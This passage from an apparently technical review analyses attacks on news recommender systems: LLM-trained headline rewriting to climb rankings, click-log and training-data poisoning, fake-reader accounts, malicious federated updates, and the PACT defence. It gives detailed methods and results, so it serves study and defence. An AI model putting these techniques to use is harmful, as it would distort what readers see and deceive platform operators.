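The model's rewrites contain phrases such as "best romance books" and "the highest quality". Oh and colleagues asked five people to compare 100 sets of three descriptions (the original, one by ATR-2FT and one by the older model GPT-2) and choose the most realistic. The judges chose ATR-2FT 32 times and GPT-2 nine times. If they always chose one of the three, they preferred the original in the other 59 cases, so the rewrites were passable but often seemed less realistic than the original.

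Some rewrites also contained invented facts. Oh and colleagues consider this less relevant in an attack, because the attacker mainly wants a higher rank. That may be true of an anonymous seller, but a newspaper that publishes a false headline may have to correct it or face a lawsuit.

### How LANCE learns from rankings

Zhao and colleagues designed LANCE for news. The attacker needs the recommender's rankings only during preparation, which has four stages.

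1. GPT-4o rewrites the title and abstract of each training article in five writing styles (humorous and journalistic, for example), three sentiments and six author personas. This makes 14 versions of each article, or 42,000 versions of 3,000 articles.
2. The recommender ranks the versions. A rewrite counts as successful if the original ranked outside the top K and the rewrite ranks inside it. It counts as failed if it does not improve the rank at all. (The formula for failure in the paper has its inequality the wrong way round, but the text makes the meaning clear.) A rewrite that climbs from place 9,000 to place 7,000 is neither.
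3. A program groups each original article with one successful and one failed rewrite.
4. A smaller language model, Llama 3.1-8B, trains on these groups until it is more likely to produce the successful kind of rewrite.

The fourth stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers normally use to fit a language model to human preferences. People compare two answers, and the model trains to produce the preferred one. In LANCE, the recommender's ranking replaces the human judgement. The loss is

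L = −E[ log σ( β log( p(s⁺|t) / p_ref(s⁺|t) ) − β log( p(s⁻|t) / p_ref(s⁻|t) ) ) ]

Here t is the original article, s⁺ the successful rewrite and s⁻ the failed one. p(s|t) is the probability that the model being trained writes s when given t, and p_ref(s|t) is the same probability for a copy of the model from before training. The first ratio measures how much likelier the successful rewrite has become, and the second does the same for the failed rewrite. σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. E is the average over all groups. β, which Zhao and colleagues set to 0.1, determines how much a change in the ratios affects the loss. The smaller β is, the further the model must move from the old copy to reduce the loss.

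At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. If training makes the successful rewrite twenty times as likely and the failed one a twentieth as likely, the logarithms of the ratios are about 3 and −3, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.44.

After training, the model rewrites a new article in one attempt, without querying the recommender. A publisher could therefore use it on an unpublished article.

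### Results on the Microsoft News data

Zhao and colleagues tested LANCE on the smaller version of MIND with three recommenders, NAML, NRMS and LSTUR. They trained the recommenders on clicks from 9 to 14 November 2019 and ran the test on data from 15 November. All three used BERT, a language model from 2018, to encode the text. NAML received titles and abstracts, NRMS only titles, and LSTUR titles and topic categories.

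The 3,000 articles used to train the attack came from the earlier days, and the 300 target articles came from the test data. Each set had equal numbers of popular, middling and unpopular articles. LANCE therefore rewrote articles it had not been trained on. Each figure in the table is an average over five runs. A lower mean rank is better for the attacker.

| Text of the targets | NAML: mean rank | NAML: exposure at 50 | NRMS: mean rank | NRMS: exposure at 50 | LSTUR: mean rank | LSTUR: exposure at 50 |
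|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21,001 | 0.29 | 20,970 | 0.11 | 20,811 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 22,193 | 0.43 | 22,901 | 0.09 | 22,241 | 0.03 |
| ATR-2FT | 20,604 | 0.52 | 21,182 | 0.17 | 21,013 | 0.06 |
| LANCE | 18,125 | 0.79 | 18,677 | 0.41 | 19,375 | 0.08 |

Of the three rewriting methods in the table, only LANCE improved the mean rank on every recommender. ATR-2FT slightly worsened it on NRMS and LSTUR. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because those two encode only the title text, which leaves less to rewrite. LANCE also had its largest effect on NAML, the only recommender that received the abstract.

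An attacker can use the freely available Llama 3.1 instead of GPT-4o for the first stage. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the attack was weaker on NAML and NRMS but stronger on LSTUR, where the mean rank reached 18,732.

### What a reader would notice

The LANCE paper's exposure figures must be the average number of target articles in a reader's top 50, because each is about fifty times the paper's figure for the share of top-50 places that targets occupy. The average NAML reader had 0.79 of the 300 targets in the top 50 after the attack, compared with 0.29 before. The paper instead describes exposure as the proportion of readers who see target articles in their top 50, which would mean that 79% of NAML's readers saw one after the attack.

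It helps to compare these numbers with chance. Chen and colleagues, who use the same dataset, count 42,416 articles in the test catalogue. If a program put the catalogue in random order, the targets would have a mean rank of about 21,200, and the average top 50 would contain

50 × 300 / 42,416 = 0.35

of them. The original articles thus had almost exactly the mean rank that chance would give them, and they appeared in the top 50 less often than chance on all three recommenders. After the attack, exposure was a little over twice the chance level on NAML and slightly above it on NRMS. On LSTUR it doubled, but only to less than a quarter of the chance level.

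For a single publisher, the NAML result means that an average target article would have been in the top 50 for about 970 of a million readers before the attack and about 2,630 after it. This is a large relative gain from a tiny base. The gain may also vary widely between articles, since a few very successful rewrites could account for most of it.

A mean rank of 18,125 is still far below anything a reader sees. The improvement of 2,876 places is about 7% of the catalogue. In the candidate lists that Vrijenhoek examined, which averaged 37 articles, a 7% shift is two or three places. This conversion is rough because it assumes that the candidates are a random sample of the catalogue, while a live service selects them by its own rules. Two or three places could still matter near the top of a page, but a better score from the final ranking model has no effect if the article never gets onto the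 candidate list.

### Recommenders that LANCE had not trained on

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the attack works on an unfamiliar recommender by training LANCE on the rankings of one recommender and using it against the other two. The table shows how many places the targets gained on average compared with the original text.

| Rankings used for training | Gain on NAML | Gain on NRMS | Gain on LSTUR |
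|---|---|---|---|
| NAML | 2,876 | 777 | 1,395 |
| NRMS | 483 | 2,293 | 1,111 |
| LSTUR | 983 | 408 | 1,436 |
| All three | 1,060 | 796 | 1,522 |

Every combination produced a gain. On LSTUR, attacks trained on another recommender did almost as well as the attack trained on LSTUR itself. On NAML and NRMS, attacks trained on another recommender achieved between a sixth and a third of the gain from the attack trained on the targeted recommender.

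Zhao and colleagues conclude that the recommenders share a weakness. That is plausible, but the three also share their text encoder and their training clicks. Zhang and colleagues found that product titles rewritten to promote a product on one recommender also worked on another only if both were built on the same language model. Titles that promoted a product on TALLRec also promoted it on CoLLM, which is built on LLaMA too, but demoted it on RecFormer, which uses Longformer. The LANCE experiment did not include a recommender with a different encoder, so it gives little idea of what would happen on a live service whose encoder the publisher doesn't know.

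### Negative and neutral wording

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o label the tone of each rewrite as positive, negative or neutral, and counted how many of each succeeded. Negative and neutral rewrites did better than positive ones. Their invented coffee headline, in which a cup "Can Save Your Heart!", is positive and so belongs to the less effective group.

They explain that bad news makes people curious and attracts clicks, while neutral news is informative and easier for the recommender to classify. But nobody clicked on the rewritten headlines, so curiosity could only have affected their rank indirectly. If readers in November 2019 clicked more on negative headlines, the recommenders would have learned to score negative words higher. Neutral rewrites may also rank well simply because they resemble ordinary news headlines and so stay closer to the recommenders' training text. The experiment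 does not distinguish between these explanations. It also used only English headlines from a single aggregator, and readers elsewhere may have different habits.

According to Zhao and colleagues, this preference distinguishes news from shopping, where positive descriptions work better. For shopping they cite Zhang and colleagues, whose results are mixed. On RecFormer, adding positive words to product titles had no effect or a harmful one, and only the rewrites by GPT-3.5 helped. It is therefore uncertain whether news differs from shopping in this way.

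### Why accuracy scores barely change

An operator who monitors only the recommender's accuracy would probably miss the attack. After LANCE rewrote all 300 targets, AUC fell from 68.49 to 68.41 on NAML, from 66.39 to 66.37 on NRMS and from 60.41 to 60.34 on LSTUR. The largest drop was 0.117% of the original value. nDCG fell by similar amounts.

In Oh and colleagues' test on books, the attack changed the recommender's prediction error by only 0.00005. Zhang and colleagues targeted one product in ten, a much larger share, and their results varied more. Under the TextFooler attack, RecFormer's nDCG fell by about 6% in one test on sports goods and not at all in another.

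Zhao and colleagues present the small change in AUC as proof of stealth, but it is small largely because the targets make up only 0.7% of the catalogue. An attack that failed completely would also leave AUC unchanged. AUC after the attack also still relies on readers' clicks on the original headlines. If a reader would have ignored the original but clicked on the rewrite, the log records the article as unclicked, so AUC falls when the recommender correctly ranks it higher for that reader.

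The operator could also use a detector, which can sometimes pick up statistical traces in the wording of machine-written headlines. If the platform stores earlier versions of a headline, it can compare their ranks.

### The same attacks with newer language models

Chen and colleagues reran the attacks to test their defence, PACT, and their results for undefended recommenders provide a second measurement of LANCE. They ran both ATR-2FT and LANCE with Gemma 4 E4B, a newer and smaller model than the original Llama. For comparison, they prompted the larger Gemma 4 31B to rewrite headlines without training it on rankings. The attacker could change only the titles. The 300 targets again came from three popularity bands, and the recommenders ranked all 42,416 articles for 50,000 combinations of reader and click history.

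| Attack | Measure | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Boost success rate | 0.503 | 0.511 | 0.506 |
| | Mean rank gain | −98 | 196 | −384 |
| | Exposure at 50 | 0.124 | 0.395 | 0.202 |
| ATR-2FT | Boost success rate | 0.557 | 0.562 | 0.518 |
| | Mean rank gain | 1,215 | 1,789 | 672 |
| | Exposure at 50 | 0.120 | 0.337 | 0.164 |
| LANCE | Boost success rate | 0.571 | 0.614 | 0.566 |
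| | Mean rank gain | 1,444 | 2,275 | 959 |
| | Exposure at 50 | 0.134 | 0.315 | 0.150 |

Chen and colleagues do not list the rank gains for the prompt-only attack, but they follow from the other ranks in the paper.

Zhao and colleagues reported boost success rates of 0.69, 0.56 and 0.57 for LANCE. It is tempting to conclude that the attack became weaker on NAML and stronger on NRMS, but the two papers measure different things. Chen and colleagues count a success when an article ranks higher for a given reader than it did before the rewrite. Zhao and colleagues count a success when the target rises "above the average rank across all users". If this means the average rank of all targets, roughly 21,000, the two definitions can give opposite answers:

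| Rank before | Rank after | Success for Zhao and colleagues? | Success for Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8,000 | yes | no |
| 40,000 | 25,000 | no | yes |

The phrase could also mean a single article's average over all readers, which would make the definitions more similar. The rates are not comparable under either reading.

If rewriting a headline moved the article up or down at random, about half of the attempts would succeed under Chen and colleagues' definition. Plain prompting, which asks a capable language model for a more engaging headline, did about as well as chance, succeeding in 50.3% to 51.1% of cases. On NAML and LSTUR, it worsened the mean rank because the losses were larger than the gains. LANCE, which is trained on rankings, succeeded in 57% to 61% of cases. That training gives an attacker an advantage, but about four in ten of LANCE's rewrites still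 didn't raise the article's rank for a given reader.

### When mean rank and exposure disagree

LANCE had a better mean rank than plain prompting on all three recommenders, but plain prompting put more targets into the top 50 on NRMS and LSTUR. The two measures can differ because mean rank takes in positions across the whole catalogue, while exposure at 50 counts only targets that reach the top 0.12%.

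Suppose a reader's list contains two targets, ranked 40th and 30,000th, and rewriting their headlines moves them to 60th and 24,000th. The mean rank improves from 15,020 to 12,030, but exposure at 50 falls from 1 to 0. The attack looks successful by mean rank, even though the only target the reader might have seen has dropped out of the top 50.

The opposite happens when rewriting moves some articles into the top 50 but drops many others by thousands of places, so that exposure rises and the mean rank gets worse. Zhao and colleagues observed this with GPT-4o on NAML, where exposure rose from 0.29 to 0.43 while the mean rank worsened from 21,001 to 22,193. Similarly, when they trained LANCE on all three recommenders at once instead of on NAML alone, exposure on NAML was higher, at 0.94, but the mean rank improved by less than half as much.

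Exposure matters more to readers and publishers, and the exposure results are much weaker than the first set. LANCE's exposure was below the chance level of 0.35 on all three recommenders. Chen and colleagues report exposure only under attack, so their figures do not show whether LANCE brought any additional targets into the top 50. The training procedure selected rewrites that moved articles into the top 50, but LANCE's clearest lead over plain prompting was in mean rank, which was far below fiftieth place.

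Chen and colleagues used newer language models but the same articles and clicks from autumn 2019. Their recommenders were also research models without the extra signals of a live service. In both studies, training on rankings moved articles up a research model's list on average. It is unknown how much of this effect readers of a live feed would see.

### Attack or headline editing

Newspapers routinely rewrite headlines to attract readers, and some research automates this for purposes unrelated to attacks. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, built a system that uses two guides to steer a language model's choice of words as it writes. They trained the guides on neutral headlines and exaggerated versions of them. Editors can adjust the weight of each guide to get anything from a plain paraphrase to a livelier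 headline they would still accept. Someone who saw only the headline could not tell whether this system or LANCE wrote it.

Aperstein and colleagues want to interest readers without misleading them, while LANCE chooses its training examples by rank alone. This difference may be smaller than it sounds when the recommender predicts clicks. If readers click on the rewritten headline more often, it deserves its higher score, but if the score rises and readers are no more likely to click, the rewrite has exploited an error in the recommender. Telling these cases apart requires showing readers the original and rewritten headlines and counting the clicks, which none of the rewriting experiments did.

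The experiments also do not establish whether the rewrites stayed accurate. Both LANCE studies instructed the language models to preserve the meaning. Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge, for each of 100 articles, which of three texts best preserved the original meaning: the LANCE rewrite, the ATR-2FT rewrite or a random article from the same category. It chose the LANCE rewrite most often, but a rewrite can be closer to the original than a random article is and still get a number or a name wrong. Chen and colleagues screened the rewrites used to train their defence for changes to names, events and quantities, but they did not filter the rewrites in the attack results by meaning. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from headlines that changed the story, which a newspaper should not publish whatever the platform has promised.

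For a rewrite that does keep the facts, the answer depends on the operator's publicised intent:

| What the operator promises to rank highly | Is a rewrite that climbs a problem? |
|---|---|
| Articles the reader is likely to click | Only if the predicted clicks rise and the real clicks do not |
| Important or original reporting | Yes, because the event and the reporting are the same as before |
| Clear, informative headlines | Only if the new headline is no clearer or more informative |

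Google's unweighted list of ranking factors does not make clear whether a headline's wording should affect its rank. Freshness and authoritativeness have nothing to do with wording, but relevance might. An operator could make this clear by promising that two headlines with the same facts will get the same rank. Anyone could test this promise if the operator let them submit pairs of headlines.

Such a promise would also have a drawback. Chen and colleagues point out that a preference for certain styles of writing is real information about a reader. A recommender that ignored wording completely could no longer match sober or playful headlines to the readers who prefer them.

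A platform would struggle to enforce any rule against promotional rewriting. Zhao (2025) notes in *From Enhancement to Exploitation* that such attacks are harder to detect than fake readers, partly because publishers are entitled to edit their own articles. The thesis also presents BALANCE, a successor to LANCE that keeps the political slant of the original article. Zhao argues that readers are more likely to notice or ignore a rewrite that conflicts with their views. If a left-leaning newspaper used BALANCE, its headlines would still sound like its own, and the platform would have little evidence that it had rewritten them to rank higher.

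## Experiments that corrupt training data or add fake readers

Promotional rewriting changes a single article, but poisoning the training data can change how the recommender scores any article after its next training run, including ones the attacker never tampered with.

### Timing, access and persistence

Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, use the example of a news website to explain the timing of an attack. The site shows each visitor the article it predicts will interest them most, records whether they click on it, and updates its selection rule at night or every few hours. Before an update, an attacker breaks into the site's systems and changes some of the day's click records. The next day, the site shows the attacker's article to the readers the attacker targeted, such as those with a particular political leaning.

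Changing a few click records can be enough to reverse a site's ranking of two articles, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the site estimates an article's appeal to one type of reader as clicks / (displays + 1). It has shown articles A and B nine times each. A has four clicks and B has two, so their scores are 0.4 and 0.2. If an attacker deletes one click on A and adds two to B, the scores become 0.3 and 0.4, and the site ranks B higher.

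Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, can read all past records and can change the recorded clicks. Only an insider or a successful intruder has this access, and either could probably put an article at the top of the page directly. They might still prefer to alter the records because that is harder to trace, although it can also change what other readers see, which could help a defender notice the attack.

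False records keep affecting the model until the operator removes them and retrains, or until they are too old to be part of the training data. Because news articles are short-lived, poisoning works for a single article only if the site retrains while that article is still on offer. Poisoning is better suited to a lasting aim, such as promoting one outlet or topic, but the promotion experiments below all target individual items.

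### TDP-CP: editing articles that people have already read

*Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on News Recommendation System by Content Perturbation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes TDP-CP, a method that takes articles in readers' click histories and replaces words in their headlines with words from the target article's headline. Suppose the target is "Council backs new bike lanes" and many readers have clicked on "Snow blocks city roads". Replacing "roads" with "lanes" makes those readers look slightly more interested in the target. After retraining on the edited histories, the recommender should rank the target higher, even though the target's text has not changed.

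The attacker looks for a sequence of edits π₁ to π_T that solves this problem:

maximise V(o\*) subject to C(π₁) + … + C(π_T) ≤ C̄

V(o\*) is the rank score of the target o\*, C is the exposure risk of an edit (the risk that somebody notices it), and C̄ is the risk budget. The researchers use the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for V, which is the average of 1/k over all readers, where k is the target's place in a reader's list. If the target is second for one reader and tenth for another, its MRR is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3.

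The risk of replacing the word w in article o with the target's word w\* is

C = freq(o) + D(w, w\*)

Here freq(o) is how often readers clicked on the article, and D is the distance between the two words' vectors. Both range from 0 to 1. If 2% of readers clicked on the snow story and "roads" and "lanes" are 0.2 apart, the penalty for the edit is 0.22. The formula penalises edits to popular articles more because more people might notice them, but those edits also affect the most click histories.

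In the main experiments, the attacker could make at most 30 edits with a risk budget of 40, so the budget could run out only if the average edit used more than 1.33. Unrelated words are about 0.5 apart on this scale, so if freq(o) is the share of readers who clicked, more than 80% of readers would need to have clicked on the average edited article. The limit of 30 edits therefore probably restricted the attack more than the risk budget did.

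**The two-stage search.** The attacker has to choose an article and then a word replacement. TDP-CP arranges the articles as the end points of a binary tree, in order of

freq(o) / D(o, o\*)

where D(o, o\*) is the distance between the article and the target. Popular articles close to the target have high values. (The paper's explanation suggests that closeness makes an article less useful, but the formula rewards it.) A neural network starts at the top of the tree and chooses left or right at each branch until it reaches an article. It then goes through a similar tree of word replacements. With 50,000 articles and 100 possible replacements in each, it makes about 16 choices and then 7, instead of comparing five million edits.

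The network learns by trial and error over 2,000 attempts. In each one, it proposes a sequence of edits and receives a reward based on the target's MRR. The attacker doesn't know when the live recommender will retrain, so the reward comes from an offline substitute that combines two other news recommenders, LSTUR and NPA.

**The influence estimate.** Retraining a recommender to calculate each reward took between 53 and 60 seconds. TDP-CP instead estimates how the parameters θ would change:

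Δθ ≈ −H⁻¹g

The vector g is the slope of the training loss on the click histories that contain the edited article. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on all histories. The more sharply the loss curves, the less the parameters move. Δθ is the change in the parameters per unit of extra weight on the affected histories. For a model with one parameter, if g = −5 and H = 50, the parameter rises by 0.1. If the target's score rises by 2 for each unit of the parameter, the score rises by 0.2.

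Zhang and colleagues report that the estimates were between 98.3% and 99.4% accurate compared with retraining, and that each took about 1.4 seconds. They call this nearly 50 times faster, but their timings show a speedup of about 40 times. With one reward per attempt, 2,000 attempts would take about 47 minutes instead of 32 hours.

### What thirty edited words achieved

The researchers used MIND and 500 target articles. They tested the attack on NAML, NRMS and DeepFM, a general model for predicting clicks. The table gives the target articles' MRR.

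| Edits | DeepFM | NAML | NRMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.152 | 0.163 |
| Random | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.176 |
| Highest value of freq / D | 0.253 | 0.240 | 0.252 |
| TDP-CP | 0.291 | 0.290 | 0.328 |

On NRMS, the target's MRR rose from the score it would get by ranking sixth for every reader to the score it would get by ranking third. The target may not have moved this way for a typical reader, because MRR weights first place so heavily that a large gain among a minority of readers could have the same effect. The lists were also much shorter than the full catalogue used in the LANCE experiments, so the two attacks' gains are not comparable.

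This is a large effect for at most thirty replaced words, but the reported averages cover all 500 targets, including the 70% used to train the attack, so they may overstate its success on new articles. The researchers describe the edits as imperceptible, but they measured only the distance between words and did not ask anyone to read the headlines.

Choosing edits by the simple formula achieved 54% to 64% of TDP-CP's gain. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has every reader's full click history, which few outsiders have. The simple formula, however, needs only the articles' texts and click counts, which a publisher has for its own articles.

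But the attacker also needs to be able to edit the articles. On an aggregator, the articles most useful to the attacker may belong to other publishers, and the operator would have to import the edited headlines before retraining. TDP-CP is most practical for somebody inside a single newspaper who can edit old articles and see readers' histories.

### How fake readers link a target to popular articles

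An attacker who uses fake readers doesn't need access to other people's articles or the operator's logs. The simplest attacks exploit collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on which ones the same people choose. Suppose four real readers have clicked on three articles: a popular one (P), another (Q), and the target (T). The attacker adds three fake readers who click on P and T.

| Reader | P | Q | T |
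|---|---|---|---|
| Real reader 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Real reader 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Real reader 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Real reader 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fake reader 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fake reader 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fake reader 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A common measure of the similarity between two articles is

readers who clicked on both / √(clicks on one × clicks on the other)

Before the attack, P's similarity is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82 to Q and zero to T, so real reader 2, who has clicked only on P, gets Q as the first recommendation. Adding the fake readers lowers P's similarity to Q to 2/√(6 × 2) = 0.58 and raises its similarity to T to 3/√(6 × 4) = 0.61, so real reader 2 now gets T first.

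Fake readers make up three of the seven accounts in this example. If P had 10,000 real clicks instead of three, the same fake readers would raise its similarity to T to only 0.015. The attacker therefore needs many accounts or well-chosen articles to click on.

In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues designed a way to make this choice with only an ordinary user's access. A program opens an item's page, records the similar items that the website recommends there, opens one of them and repeats. The attacker trains a substitute model on these lists and uses it to plan the fake clicks. The researchers collected lists from live websites, but for ethical reasons they tested the attack only on datasets. On a news site, an attacker would have to keep collecting lists as new articles replaced old ones.

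### IndirectAD and the number of accounts

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of all users, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. Its method is meant to reduce this to 0.05%, or 500 accounts, by first promoting a "trigger" item that is easier to recommend than the target.

The attacker trains a substitute model on part of the platform's data and tests how easily each candidate item can be promoted. The most easily promoted item becomes the trigger. The fake users click on both the trigger and the target, and an optimisation procedure adjusts their other clicks to promote both items. Real users who are recommended the trigger then become more likely to be recommended the target too.

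The experiments used Amazon books and craft products, computer games from Steam, and film ratings from MovieLens, but no news. On the book data, an attack with ten fake users (0.1%) raised the share of targeted users with the target book in their top 20 from zero to 1.14%. With five fake users, the share rose to 0.38%. An older attack, which promotes the target book directly, left the share at zero in both cases.

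These results rest on very small counts. All the main results for books are whole multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that 1.14% represents 12 appearances in 1,050 opportunities. The targeted users also had similar tastes. When the targets were chosen at random, the share with ten fake users was 0.40%, so an attacker may find it easier to reach a group with shared interests than the whole readership.

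The required access is realistic for a shop, since Amazon has released large datasets of past reviews. MIND is also public, but its articles date from 2019, so it has no clicks on today's news for training a substitute model. An attacker would need recent clicks from the platform or a similar one. Speed is less of an obstacle, since choosing a trigger from the 500 most popular books preserved 95.5% of the effect and took about eight minutes, compared with almost three and a half hours for all 20,679.

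Mao and colleagues state that their results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms, which also use measures such as bot detection. Most of the news recommenders described earlier depend more on text than on joint clicks. Fake clicks could still distort their recommendations after retraining, by making it appear that readers of one type of article click on another, but IndirectAD did not test this.

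### Federated training: sending model updates instead of clicks

In federated training, readers' clicks stay on their phones or computers. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random selection of devices. Each device trains the model on its reader's clicks and sends back an update, which is the difference between the new parameters and the old ones. The server combines the updates in a weighted average:

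g = (s₁g₁ + … + s_k g_k) / (s₁ + … + s_k)

where g₁ to g_k are the updates from k devices and s₁ to s_k are the numbers of training examples they report. This protects readers' privacy, but the operator can no longer check whether an update came from real clicks. An attacker who controls a device can send any numbers.

Yi, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *UA-FedRec*, used this weakness to make recommendations worse for everybody. Their attack is untargeted, meaning that it doesn't promote any particular article. It has three parts:

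- **Article vectors.** The malicious devices train the model to treat similar articles as different and dissimilar ones as similar. For instance, the vectors of two articles about video games move apart, while the vector of an article about the war in Ukraine moves closer to one of them.
- **Reader vectors.** The devices estimate how honest updates would change the part of the model that represents readers, and send changes in the opposite direction. They limit the size of these changes so that the updates don't stand out.
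- **Reported examples.** The devices exaggerate the number of examples they trained on.

The exaggeration has a large effect because most readers click so little. In MIND, the average device has 3.14 examples, with a standard deviation of 3.00. A malicious device reports the average plus three standard deviations, rounded down to 12. In a round with 49 average devices, its update has a weight of about 7% instead of 2%. Some honest readers have as many as 62 examples, so a report of 12 does not look suspicious.

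### Results on Microsoft's news data

The researchers simulated federated training on MIND and on Feeds, a dataset of clicks by 10,000 users of the Microsoft News app in August 2020. One percent of the devices were malicious, and the server selected 50 devices per round, so about four rounds in ten included at least one malicious device. The table shows AUC, where a score of 50 is equivalent to random guessing.

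| Model and data | No attack | UA-FedRec | UA-FedRec with Norm-Bounding | UA-FedRec with Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRMS, MIND | 66.73 | 55.81 | 57.00 | 60.30 |
| LSTUR, MIND | 66.67 | 54.33 | 55.24 | 59.87 |
| NRMS, Feeds | 65.05 | 58.96 | 59.73 | 61.02 |
| LSTUR, Feeds | 65.17 | 59.36 | 61.83 | 61.70 |

Norm-Bounding limits the size of each update, and Multi-Krum averages only updates that are close to others. Neither restored the original accuracy. On Feeds, Multi-Krum reduced the AUC of NRMS to 62.51 even without an attack.

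On MIND, the attack removed about two thirds or more of the models' advantage over chance. If an operator has promised relevant articles, this departs from that intent for all readers. But it is far easier to notice than LANCE, which barely changed AUC. A saboteur or competitor might have a motive for it, but a publisher who wants more readers would gain nothing directly.

Yi and colleagues assume that the attacker can use the code, model and clicks on the malicious devices and knows some news headlines, but does not know how the server combines updates. This is plausible for an app that trains its model on readers' devices, which their owners can inspect. An attacker who knew only a tenth of the articles could still reduce the AUC of NRMS on MIND to 56.02. Controlling 1% of devices is harder, because it would mean 10,000 devices on a service with a million readers, but the researchers report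 that the attack still worked with 0.1%.

The same experiments included fake readers who falsified their clicks but let the model train normally. Some reversed their click labels, and others clicked only on unpopular articles. When fake readers made up 1% of devices, these attacks left the AUC of NRMS on MIND almost unchanged, at 66.69 and 66.72. Crude false clicks therefore did little overall damage to the recommender, although they may still have promoted individual articles.

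### Targeting one group of readers

*Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) combines federated poisoning with promotion to a chosen subgroup of users. The attacker selects a few items typical of that subgroup, such as medicines and canes for older shoppers. The malicious devices invent user vectors for people who chose those items and for people who chose different ones. They then send updates that move the promoted item's vector towards the first set and away from the second.

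The experiments used data on film ratings and computer games. On the larger film dataset, with 0.1% malicious users (about six accounts), the target items reached the top five recommendations for every user in the chosen subgroup but for only 3.8% of other users. The separation was much weaker on the games data, where the targets reached the top ten for everyone in the subgroup and for 57.7% of other users.

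The attacker needs access to the shared model in each round and control of its own devices, which is standard in federated training. The film and game recommenders store a separate vector for each item, so the attacker can move the target's vector directly. The news recommender NRMS calculates an article's vector from its headline, so an attacker would have to change the encoder, which would also affect other articles with similar wording. An attacker who overcame this obstacle could promote a political article to one group while most other readers saw no change.

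A server can protect itself by taking the median of the updates for each parameter instead of their average. This stopped Spattack completely on both film datasets but not on the games data, and Yan and colleagues found that it also made recommendations noticeably worse. The loss of accuracy was severe in Yi and colleagues' tests on news, where using the median reduced the AUC of NRMS on MIND from 66.73 to 56.05 without any attacker, about as large a drop as UA-FedRec caused.

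### Recommenders that generate an article's identifier

Some newer recommenders generate the identifier of the next item piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence, instead of scoring a list of candidates. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) attacked such systems with invented click histories in which a popular trigger item comes just before the target item. In a preliminary test, these made up 1% of the training histories. Among users who had just chosen the trigger, the share with the target in their top ten rose by 43.3 percentage points on Amazon industrial products and by 9.8 points on short videos. Invented histories without the trigger raised it by 0.1 and 1.3 points.

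A news service that adopted this design might be vulnerable to the same attack, with the day's biggest story as the trigger, but the experiments did not include news. The full method assumes that the attacker can submit any click history to the recommender and see what it recommends. News readers cannot do this directly, so the attacker would have to build each history by clicking through articles with a separate account, and finish before the stories went out of date.

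## Experiments that train recommenders to resist manipulation

Two general countermeasures against adversarial examples are voting among several models and adversarial training.

In a vote, the operator runs several classifiers on the same article and takes the majority's answer. Suppose an edit misleads each of three classifiers 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, the edit would mislead at least two of them about 22% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). If they always erred together, the vote would fail 30% of the time, as often as a single classifier. Real classifiers usually fall between these extremes, because those trained on similar articles learn many of the same word associations.

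An attacker can also plan for a defence that combines several recommenders. When LANCE trained on the rankings of three recommenders at once, its rewrites rose in all three rankings, so averaging the recommenders' scores would probably not have removed the gain.

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. In the invented wolf example, adding "normally" moved an article from National to Economy because Economy articles used the word slightly more often. The operator could add National articles containing "normally" to the training set until the word was equally common under both labels. Adding the word would then no longer affect how an article is classified, but the attacker could try another of the 20,000 dictionary words.

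A recommender has no correct label for a rewritten headline, because the log records only whether a reader clicked on the original, not whether the same reader would have clicked on the rewrite. PACT, the defence that Chen and colleagues designed against promotional rewriting, therefore uses the original headline's score as the standard.

### How PACT works

PACT has three steps.

1. **Pool.** Language models rewrite the headlines of training articles in 16 ways. Eight use Qwen3.6, with prompts that imitate four publishers (CNN, The New York Times, the National Enquirer and The Sun) or ask for one of four tones, from professional to sensational. Four use Muse Glimmer, with prompts for positive, negative, neutral and attention-grabbing versions. The last four come from LANCE and ATR-2FT, each trained with two different language models. A screening step removes duplicates and rewrites that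 change names, events, quantities, timing or attribution.
2. **Sample.** Whenever an article comes up in training, the program draws one rewrite at random from that article's pool. The extra computation stays the same however large the pool is, and the recommender meets different rewrites on later visits.
3. **Align.** The training procedure penalises any difference between the original's score and the rewrite's score for the same reader.

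The penalty for one pair is

d = [(f(h, x′) − f(h, x)) / τ]²

where h is the reader's click history, x the original article and x′ the same article with the rewritten headline. τ is the typical spread of scores within one reader's candidate list, which Chen and colleagues measure once and then keep fixed. Dividing by τ makes the penalty comparable between recommenders whose scores have different ranges. The full loss is

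L = L_rec + λ(½D₊ + ½D₋)

L_rec is the ordinary click loss, −log p, calculated on the original headlines. D₊ is the average penalty for clicked articles, and D₋ is the average for unclicked ones. Each has a weight of one half so that the unclicked articles, which outnumber the clicked ones by up to four to one, don't dominate. λ, set to 0.3, is the weight on consistency relative to predicting clicks.

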